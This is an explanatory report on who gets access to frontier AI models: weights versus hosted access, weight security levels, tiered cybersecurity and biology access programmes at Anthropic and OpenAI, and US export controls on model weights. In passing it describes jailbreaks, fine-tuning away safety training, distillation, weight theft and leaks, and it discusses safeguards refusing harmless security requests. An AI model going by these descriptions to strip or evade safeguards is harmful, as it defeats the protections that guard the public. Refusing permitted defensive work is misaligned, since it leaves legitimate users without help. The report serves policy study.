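# Who gets access to frontier AI models, evaluation tools and safety research

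## What is being shared or withheld?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. Developers share these models in different ways with different groups. One organisation may run a copy of a model on its own machines, while another can only type questions into a website, and a government laboratory may examine a model before its release. People who write about AI policy call all of these arrangements "access". Developers make most of the decisions about access, though governments have a growing role.

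The developers, or labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They hold the models and are the first to decide who else may have them. Customers range from individuals with a chat subscription to companies and public bodies that build their own products on a model. Government testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, do similar work outside government and the labs. Labs also want to know how their rivals' models work, and can often buy access like any other customer.

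### Weights and hosted access

The core of a language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them in small steps, over an enormous amount of text, until the model predicts that text well. A computer answers a question by running it through a fixed sequence of calculations, called the architecture, that uses the weights at every step. Anyone with the weights, the architecture and suitable hardware can therefore run the model without relying on the company that trained it.

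In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a US research organisation, explained why a thief would target a model's weights first. The weights combine in one place the results of the computing time, data and research that make a model expensive. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid that expense but would still need the model's architecture, which he might infer from the structure of the weights, and the hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

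Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and offers hosted access. The model runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and users send and receive text through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software connect to the model. Because all of this text passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can log requests and study them for patterns of misuse, filter the model's inputs and outputs, and close accounts.

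These controls depend on the developer using them. Anthropic promises many customers that it will keep none of their data. *Previous goals*, the company's archive of its safety targets, acknowledges that doing this for everyone would greatly hamper the detection of misuse. Anthropic also has classifiers, programs that check exchanges and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of one of the company's own risk reports, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. A developer can at least correct such a mistake on its own servers.

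A developer cannot cut off access once somebody else holds the weights, because the holder has no account to close and can make further copies. Filters and monitoring are separate software and are not included in the file. The weights do retain the effects of training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with a cheap form of fine-tuning, which is additional training on a small set of chosen examples. The paper also describes WormGPT, a tool for criminals that appeared in 2023. Its creator started from GPT-J 6B, an open model, and claimed to have fine-tuned it on data about malware.

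Hosting a model does not fully protect it from copying either. A customer can send it many questions, collect the answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues note that the allegation concerned abuse of OpenAI's API rather than a break-in. Distillation produces a new model with some of the original's abilities, while the original weights stay with the developer.

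### GPT-2 and LLaMA

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 helped shape the later debate. In February the company announced the language model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University had already published their own replica of the full model in August. Staging the release let OpenAI watch how people used each version before publishing the next, but it could not have withdrawn a version after publishing it. The replica also showed that withholding a model may delay access only briefly if outsiders have the means to reproduce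 it. GPT-2 was weak by 2026 standards, so the lack of evident harm from its release is poor evidence about what would happen with a strong model.

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers whose applications it had approved. Weights are the one form of access that a recipient can pass on in full, and within about a week the full model was on BitTorrent, a network where users download files from each other rather than from a central server. Hurel and colleagues class the case as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors combined with inadequate protection. RAND treated the leak as irreversible. It counted LLaMA, and arguably a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024, among the most capable models of their time.

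### Forms of access, from outputs to weights

Access to a model can range from a chat window to a copy of the weights, and specialists classify it by how much of the model the user can see. With black-box access, a user sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or a selection of its internal values. White-box access lets the user inspect the whole computation. Definitions vary. Hurel and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune as grey-box access and include training data and internal documents in white-box access, while other definitions cover only the model itself.

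Ordinary customers have access to **outputs only**. They can use the model for their work, measure how well it performs, and look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick it into ignoring its safety training. The developer risks misuse and distillation, and Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that an outsider could also steal part of a commercial language model. Testers face serious limits. They can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and Stephen Casper and colleagues have argued that an evaluator who knows nothing about a model's design may misunderstand why it gave an answer.

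In **fine-tuning through the developer**, the customer supplies examples, the developer continues the training on its own computers, and the customer uses the altered model through the same hosted connection. A company can use this to fit a model to its own documents. A tester can compare the model's behaviour before and after to find out how easily fine-tuning weakens its safeguards. The risk for the developer is that a customer weakens them on purpose. A jailbreak ends with the session, whereas fine-tuning changes the model for everyone who uses the altered version. Because the developer still holds the weights, it can inspect the examples before training and delete the altered model afterward.

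Labs keep versions of their models with no built-in refusals, called helpful-only models, for research and safety testing. Evaluators need a model like this to find out what a model can do, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Helpful-only access fits badly on a scale from black-box access, where users see only outputs, to white-box access, where they can inspect the model's internal values. Someone with black-box access to a helpful-only model may have something more dangerous than a researcher with white-box access to a well-guarded one. Anyone who steals the password to a helpful-only model can also use it without facing refusals.

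**Internal activations.** Activations are the intermediate values that a model computes as it processes text, and they differ with every input. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes how outside evaluators can use them. A sparse autoencoder, a small additional network, separates the activations into features that a person can interpret. Evaluators can also add a steering vector to the activations to push the model towards, for example, more caution, and then measure how its answers change. Tlaie and Farrell compare testing without such tools to doing biology without a microscope. They hope that internal inspection will reveal harmful abilities in whatever setting the model runs, though they concede that even developers understand little of how models work internally. Attackers can use the same information to design better jailbreaks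 or to work out how the lab built the model.

Someone who holds the **full weights** can do all of the above without asking anyone, and can also alter the model permanently, build a hidden trigger into it, or give it away. The developer loses both its control over the model and its commercial advantage. A partial remedy for testers is what Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access, which in principle lets them run any analysis on the model indirectly but not copy its parameters.

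Hurel and colleagues tried to grade these risks through workshops and consultations with 39 experts. For people who can only query a model, they rated the risk of jailbreaks high and the risk of theft medium. For people who can read a model's internals, they rated the risks of theft and accidental exposure high. They rated permission to change the internals as the riskiest overall, with high risks of tampering, jailbreaks and real-world misuse. They call these expert judgements indicative, and some of the attacks remain hypothetical. Google, which has its own models to protect, supported the project. The ratings still give a reason to match precautions to the kind of access, which is relevant to deciding how much access outside evaluators should get.

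### The model, the tests and the findings

A lab may withhold models, evaluation tools or safety research, and it has a different reason for each. It restricts a model because of what a user could do with it, or because a competitor could profit from it. A test used to evaluate the model loses its value when its questions and answers become public, since developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. A good score would then show only that the model had been trained on the test. Some tests are also hazardous to publish, because a set of questions about making a pathogen, with a marking guide, is itself instructional material.

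A finding that a model fails under a particular attack helps both the people who repair the model and the people who want to use the attack. Hurel and colleagues gave evaluation data and results a high rating for accidental exposure, since a leak would reveal sensitive findings and methods, and a medium rating for jailbreaks, because the results reveal known weaknesses and defences. Anthropic removed passages from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to keep attackers from learning too much about its defences. All full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the whole text.

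Findings about how to build better models are harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers these techniques and design knowledge, which are spread over source code, documents, messages and people's memories. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass some of this knowledge on, and RAND identified 44 ways an attacker might get it. Keeping a model's weights on guarded servers therefore does little to stop an engineer from taking such knowledge to a new job.

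### Guarding the weights

Withholding a model's weights works only if nobody steals them. In a 2024 report, RAND listed 38 ways to steal them, including stolen passwords, bribery and armed break-ins. It also defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop, with each level including the protections of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
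|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, logs of all sensitive interactions, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Software interfaces that hinder copying, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
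| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state cyber agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Limits on output rely on the difference in size between a frontier model's weights, which take up terabytes, and its answers to customers, which are short. A narrow connection can carry the answers and still make a copy of the weights slow to extract. RAND's experts disagreed about how well this works and how much it would burden legitimate users. They broadly agreed on the two lowest security levels and much less on the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND considered SL5 impossible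 to achieve in 2024.

Labs generally do not state where they stand on this scale, as the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, acknowledged before offering an estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter essay, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3. This is an outsider's judgement, but the essay gives some supporting detail, crediting Anthropic with a few measures at or near SL4, including limits on outgoing data enforced through the network rather than the hardware.

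Anthropic uses its own scale. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures, known as ASL-3, that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had established that its models required them. Its policy aimed to protect weights against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies, but excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. In October 2026 Anthropic still described its goal as being "highly protected against most attackers" and added that it could not assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. It has set a deadline of July 1, 2027 for broadly hardening its internal systems. It has also built prototypes of isolated working environments, which it was sceptical about in May, and plans to run some models in them soon. It gave less attention to the physical security these environments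 would need. These measures are consistent with the SL3 estimate and fall far short of SL5. Governments can also add legal barriers, chiefly through export controls.

Securing a model's weights does not prevent unauthorised access to the hosted model. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor. This happened on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its programme for releasing the model to a limited set of users.

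## How do labs decide who may use their strongest models?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it offered the model to only about 50 organisations. OpenAI had opened a programme for vetted security workers two months earlier. Both companies now run tiered access, in which different groups of users get different models, or the same model with different safeguards. Most of the tiers concern cybersecurity, and a few smaller ones concern biology.

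### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic found it especially good at finding vulnerabilities (mistakes in software that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (programs that use them). Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes a company statement that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at this work. Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, because they must find a flaw before they can fix it. Anthropic therefore gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, hoping that they would fix its flaws before attackers had anything as capable.

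Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. These partners were to use the model for defensive work. More than 40 other organisations got access because they build or maintain critical software. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits, so cost was probably a smaller obstacle than getting admitted. Anthropic also committed to donating $4 million to open-source security groups.

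By June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements before they got the model, but the announcement did not spell these out or explain how Anthropic had made its estimate. An organisation that was not chosen therefore could not tell how close it had come to qualifying.

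Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A programme with about 200 members could reach only a very small fraction of them.

Anthropic did not publish the names of the new members. Bug.hr's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*, a Croatian news report, repeated a partial list that the Financial Times had obtained from an unnamed source. The list included Samsung, the login company Okta, NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The report about ENISA seems to have been premature. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) described months of negotiation over what the agency would get. The European Commission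 confirmed only in September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

On June 9 Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and against distillation. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Three days later a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both products, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Anthropic kept the two-product design when it restored access.

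Suppose an engineer at a water company has repaired a flaw in the software that controls its pumps, and she asks for a working exploit to check that the repair holds. On Fable 5, classifiers flag her request as cybersecurity work and stop the model from answering. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead, and Anthropic tells her about the switch. She may still not get the exploit, because Opus 4.8 has cyber safeguards too. If her company reaches Fable through its own software, its programmers also have to plan for declined requests, as Anthropic warned developers.

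If her employer belongs to Glasswing, she can send the same request to Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable without those classifiers and can write the exploit.

Anthropic generally keeps the exchange for 30 days in both cases, even when a business customer reaches the model through another company's cloud. An attacker can split a job into many requests that each look harmless, and the company needs a record to connect them. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

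Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions in Anthropic's early data. That average includes sessions spent writing essays or building spreadsheets, so the rate for a security team is likely much higher. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards would catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later reported that the newest safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests. Part of the improvement came from Anthropic changing its rules to let users search for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, though not develop exploits.

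Because Fable and Mythos share a model, someone who gets past Fable's classifiers has something close to Mythos without having applied for it. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale.

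In August Anthropic added a form of indirect access to Mythos. Customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, can have Mythos 5 search their software for flaws and suggest repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can steer the model, whereas a user who only receives a repair has much less room to do so. The engineer at the water company could get a suggested repair this way, but still couldn't get an exploit to test it with.

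### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI began with a larger and more open programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it launched in February 2026. In April it said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. People who proved their identity would meet fewer refusals when they used its models for security work. Users in the highest tiers could also use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from limiting what models can do towards checking who uses them.

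OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria that it could increasingly apply through automated checks. Willison (2026), a blogger, was unconvinced, noting that users could verify themselves with a photo of a government ID but still had to fill in a separate application form to get the best security tools.

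In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how the tiers differed in practice. When a user asks for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. The same model writes the demonstration for a user with Trusted Access. If the user then asks the model to run it against a live system, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. In these examples, the user gives no proof of permission to test the system. OpenAI relies on its earlier vetting, monitoring, and the user's promise to do only authorised work.

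A restricted model is not always the strongest one for a given job. GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable. The next version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, also had extra training in some security skills. It beat the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one test of exploit writing but did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were running into high refusal rates on frontier models. OpenAI responded by dividing access under its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, while Daybreak Red adds the specialised models for people who test systems by attacking them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gave results from an internal test made up of advanced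 requests, such as getting around login checks:

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference here because it removes only one of OpenAI's two layers of protection. For Blue users, OpenAI switches off the separate system that screens requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol is also trained to refuse dangerous ones. The test covers only advanced requests, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with routine work such as reviewing code.

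OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, delaying its release because of the model's hacking ability. It released Astra to the public in September with standard safeguards. Only Red organisations can get reduced refusals on Astra, although OpenAI is working on extending them to Blue. Blue users can get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but on Astra they have the same safeguards as the public. Even Red organisations need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, which is a different model. OpenAI's arrangement for Astra is much like the one for Fable and Mythos.

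### Biology

Anthropic's older models blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 passes most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic broadened these safeguards partly because of a test in which Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos 5 did better than specialised protein models without any training for the task, and the same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

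For a time, ordinary biologists could use only Anthropic's weaker Opus models for their professional work. Anthropic worked with the US government on an access programme for life scientists and has enrolled its first participants. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers can now apply to use the model of that name through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for cybersecurity does not remove the biology safeguards, so a company that works in both fields needs both approvals.

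OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted services to selected institutions that already have a contract with the company. OpenAI looks at their biosafety and security controls, among other things. Independent researchers cannot join this programme, but those who work in cybersecurity can apply for Daybreak Blue.

### Criteria, checks and refusals

Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's system of open applications. In October 2026 it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. The programme now has three tiers and includes recent Mythos models. The table compares it with Glasswing and Daybreak, using the two companies' published rules.

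| | Project Glasswing | Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Organisations with critical software, chosen by Anthropic | Anyone doing security work for the defensive tier; only organisations for the two offensive tiers | Individuals and organisations for Blue; only organisations for Red, with a few exceptions |
| Identity checks | Unspecified security requirements | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; registration details for organisations | Identity verification, plus a physical security key for individuals |
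| Monitoring | 30-day retention since Mythos 5 | Data retention, with exemptions | Monitoring for misuse; no automatic right to zero retention |
| After a rejection | No stated procedure | Applicants can try again after seven days | No stated appeal |
| Public membership | Launch partners, but not the June group | No list in the programme's rules | Some partners, including Akamai |

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is unusually specific about the evidence applicants must provide. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Applicants verify their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have basic security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within two days.

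**Red Team Access** is for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. An established testing firm can qualify if it has recently been credited with discovering a vulnerability or holds a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show some recent work. Up to 75 people in an organisation can have access. Anthropic warns that meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval.

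The highest tier, **Specialized Access**, allows up to 25 people to test systems such as power grids and the networks that move money between banks. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and sets no target response time.

OpenAI publishes less detail about its decisions. It considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last requires judging how important an applicant is, which fits poorly with OpenAI's wish for objective criteria. OpenAI has also narrowed access for individuals. In August it announced that approved individuals could have Red, but it now tells individuals to apply for Blue.

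Neither company's rules mention independent review of a rejection. Anthropic's seven-day rule lets applicants submit better evidence, but Anthropic again makes the decision. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Cloud companies complicate the monitoring. Google is a member of Glasswing and sells Claude through its cloud. Customers in the verification programme who use Claude there must switch on data sharing with Anthropic. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support the human review of safety warnings that Anthropic normally requires. For now, only customers exempt from data retention can use the programme on Bedrock.

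### Head starts and kingmakers

One argument for tiered access is that a single rule for everybody is hard to set. Criminals can use a public model that writes exploits, but a model that refuses can't help an engineer at a water company test her repair. By checking users first, a lab can help the engineer without giving everyone the same access, and can give her a head start while attackers have weaker tools. Whether the head start makes software safer also depends on repairs, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing the flaws its models find is now the slow part of the work.

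Tiers should also make misuse easier to trace. The lab knows which organisation has an account, can limit it to named staff and can examine a month of requests after an incident. But some approved customers are exempt and can use Mythos 5.2 without Anthropic keeping their data, which weakens this argument. Anthropic plans to close this gap with automated safety checks on data stored in the customer's own cloud. Vetting an organisation also does not guarantee control over everyone connected to it, as the reported misuse of a contractor's access to Mythos Preview showed.

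*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) makes the main objection to selective access, which is that it lets labs influence which security companies succeed. These companies used to compete on staff, data and equipment, and now they also compete on access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were on the original access list, and rivals who were not had to compete with weaker tools. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the labs earn money from dangerous capabilities while they consider selling shares to the public. This commercial interest does not prove that the labs chose members for profit, but outsiders cannot check while the criteria and most of the names are private.

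OpenAI tries to verify as many legitimate defenders as it can, while Anthropic keeps expanding access. Anthropic's October rules address much of the complaint about access, since a small testing firm can now see what evidence it needs. The rules help less at the top tier, Specialized Access, where decisions still depend on case-by-case review.

Anthropic also offers defenders the results of Mythos through other companies' security products, so a hospital could benefit from the model without applying for access. The hospital's security vendor still needs Anthropic's approval to build Mythos into its product, and a competitor without approval has to sell a weaker one.

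## Can export controls keep model weights in a country?

Labs set their own access tiers and can change them at will. A government can go further and make it illegal to send a model's weights abroad without permission. The United States has published one export control specifically for weights, which took effect in January 2025. Officials never enforced it, and the government rescinded it in November 2026, so its wording is the best evidence of how such a control would work.

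### How a US export control works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations. These include the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of sensitive item a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, meaning information rather than equipment.

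An exporter finds its item's code on the control list and checks whether the destination requires a licence. If it does, the exporter may still qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission with conditions. Otherwise it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which may start from a presumption of approval or denial, or judge each case separately. BIS can change these policies without changing the list. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Other controls depend on who will use an item and for what purpose.

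Sending a file to another country counts as an export. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. A lab in San Francisco might therefore need a licence before letting an engineer on a work visa open a controlled model's weights in its own office.

The regulations don't cover published information, which roughly means information available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. That includes a file that anyone can download and share. But according to a summary of the weights rule on Mondaq, which carries law firms' articles, an open-weight model's status would depend on its licence terms.

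### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule dealt with chips, but it also created Export Control Classification Number 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and the total included fine-tuning as well as the original training.

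BIS explained that training a simple model with N weights on D pieces of data takes about 6ND operations. For each piece of data, the computer performs two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A language model with one trillion weights would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, if every token used every weight.

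BIS set the threshold at the frontier because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. According to Mondaq, BIS believed that no existing model met the threshold but expected the most advanced models to reach it soon.

Sending the weights of a model above the threshold to any country required a licence. BIS would presume denial except for 18 favoured destinations, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there or in the United States could use a licence exception. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also let these companies store weights in most other countries if the site met certain security standards. This mattered to labs that wanted to run their models on servers close to foreign customers.

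The licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to employees of companies from the United States or the 18 destinations. The engineer in San Francisco could therefore have worked on a controlled model without a licence, and her employer would have had to rely on its own security to stop her taking a copy.

The control also applied to weights trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export rules. A French company that trained a model in France on such chips would have needed permission from the US government to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. BIS justified this by saying that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology.

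BIS wrote the rule so that a small model distilled from a controlled one would usually be controlled too. Otherwise, such a model might have stayed below the threshold, because distillation can take relatively little training. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to count the operations that produced the data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model.

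There were no new restrictions on hosted access, so a company in Brazil could use a controlled model through an API, though it probably could not have obtained the weights.

### How the open-weight exemptions worked

The rule had three exemptions related to open models. It did not control published weights. A developer could also train a published model further and keep the result private without a licence, provided the extra training stayed within a set limit. The rule also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open model, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them.

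The second and third exemptions both depended on a number defined in Note 2 to the entry. It is the number of operations a developer using the most efficient published methods would need to match the best published model. This can differ from the number the model's creator used, because the creator may have trained it inefficiently. BIS added that the number should not fall as methods improved, so that exporters could rely on it.

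The allowance was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the Note 2 number, whichever was higher. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation itself, which binds exporters, uses 2.5 × 10²⁵.

Suppose a US company takes an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and trains it further with another 1.5 × 10²⁵. It keeps the new weights private and wants to send them to a customer in Brazil. The total is 2.15 × 10²⁶, well over the threshold, but the addition is below 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the company needs no licence, whatever the Note 2 number is.

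The company then adds another 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The rule measured the finished model against the published one it came from, so both rounds most naturally count, for a total of 4.5 × 10²⁵. If the starting model is the best one published and its creator trained it efficiently, the Note 2 number is 2 × 10²⁶. The total is less than a quarter of that, 5 × 10²⁵, so the company still needs no licence. It does need one if the Note 2 number is below 1.8 × 10²⁶, because the total is then more than a quarter of it.

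| Note 2 number | Allowance | After adding 1.5 × 10²⁵ | After adding another 3 × 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | No licence | Licence |
| 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | No licence | Licence |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | No licence | No licence |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | No licence | No licence |

If the company instead went back to the original model and added only 3 × 10²⁵, it would need a licence when the Note 2 number was below 1.2 × 10²⁶.

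The last row of the table shows what could happen after somebody publishes a larger and more capable open model. The Note 2 number rises to 4 × 10²⁶ and the allowance doubles. The company's model, with a total of 2.45 × 10²⁶ operations, is then below the Note 2 number, so the exemption for weaker models also covers it. A model that needed a licence could therefore become exempt even though neither the model nor the regulation had changed.

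A company would have struggled to work out the Note 2 number by itself. It could rely on BIS guidance, use a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if they had published one, or ask BIS to classify its model.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

Industry objected to the rule at once, mainly because of its controls on chips. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quoted Ned Finkle of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as saying the rule would do nothing for US security and weaken American competitiveness. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, urged the incoming Trump administration to withdraw it.

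Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025. That month BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, and promised to rescind it formally and write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The entry for weights remained in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when a BIS rule removing it and the provision on weights trained abroad took effect, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

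The control list no longer has an entry for model weights. General restrictions on dealing with prohibited users still apply. In June 2026, the US government used export law against two hosted Claude models without relying on a restriction on exporting their weights.

### Controlling remote use of chips

The November rule deals mainly with advanced chips. A Chinese company that cannot legally import these chips may still rent time on them remotely from a data centre in another country. BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the restriction on remote access a significant policy shift.

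An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is, and BIS adds together the capacity of separate sites that work as one.

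BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The agency's main threshold for controlling a data-centre chip is a TPP of 4,800, so 2,500 chips at that level would have a combined TPP of 12 million. With 16-bit numbers, which developers often use for training, these chips could perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would need to run nonstop at full speed for more than four years to complete 10²⁶ operations.

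The new limit is therefore far below what a company would need to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. It will also apply to customers who want to run existing models or train smaller ones. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and notes that under the AI Diffusion Rule, low-volume orders could contain more than twice as much computing power without needing a licence.

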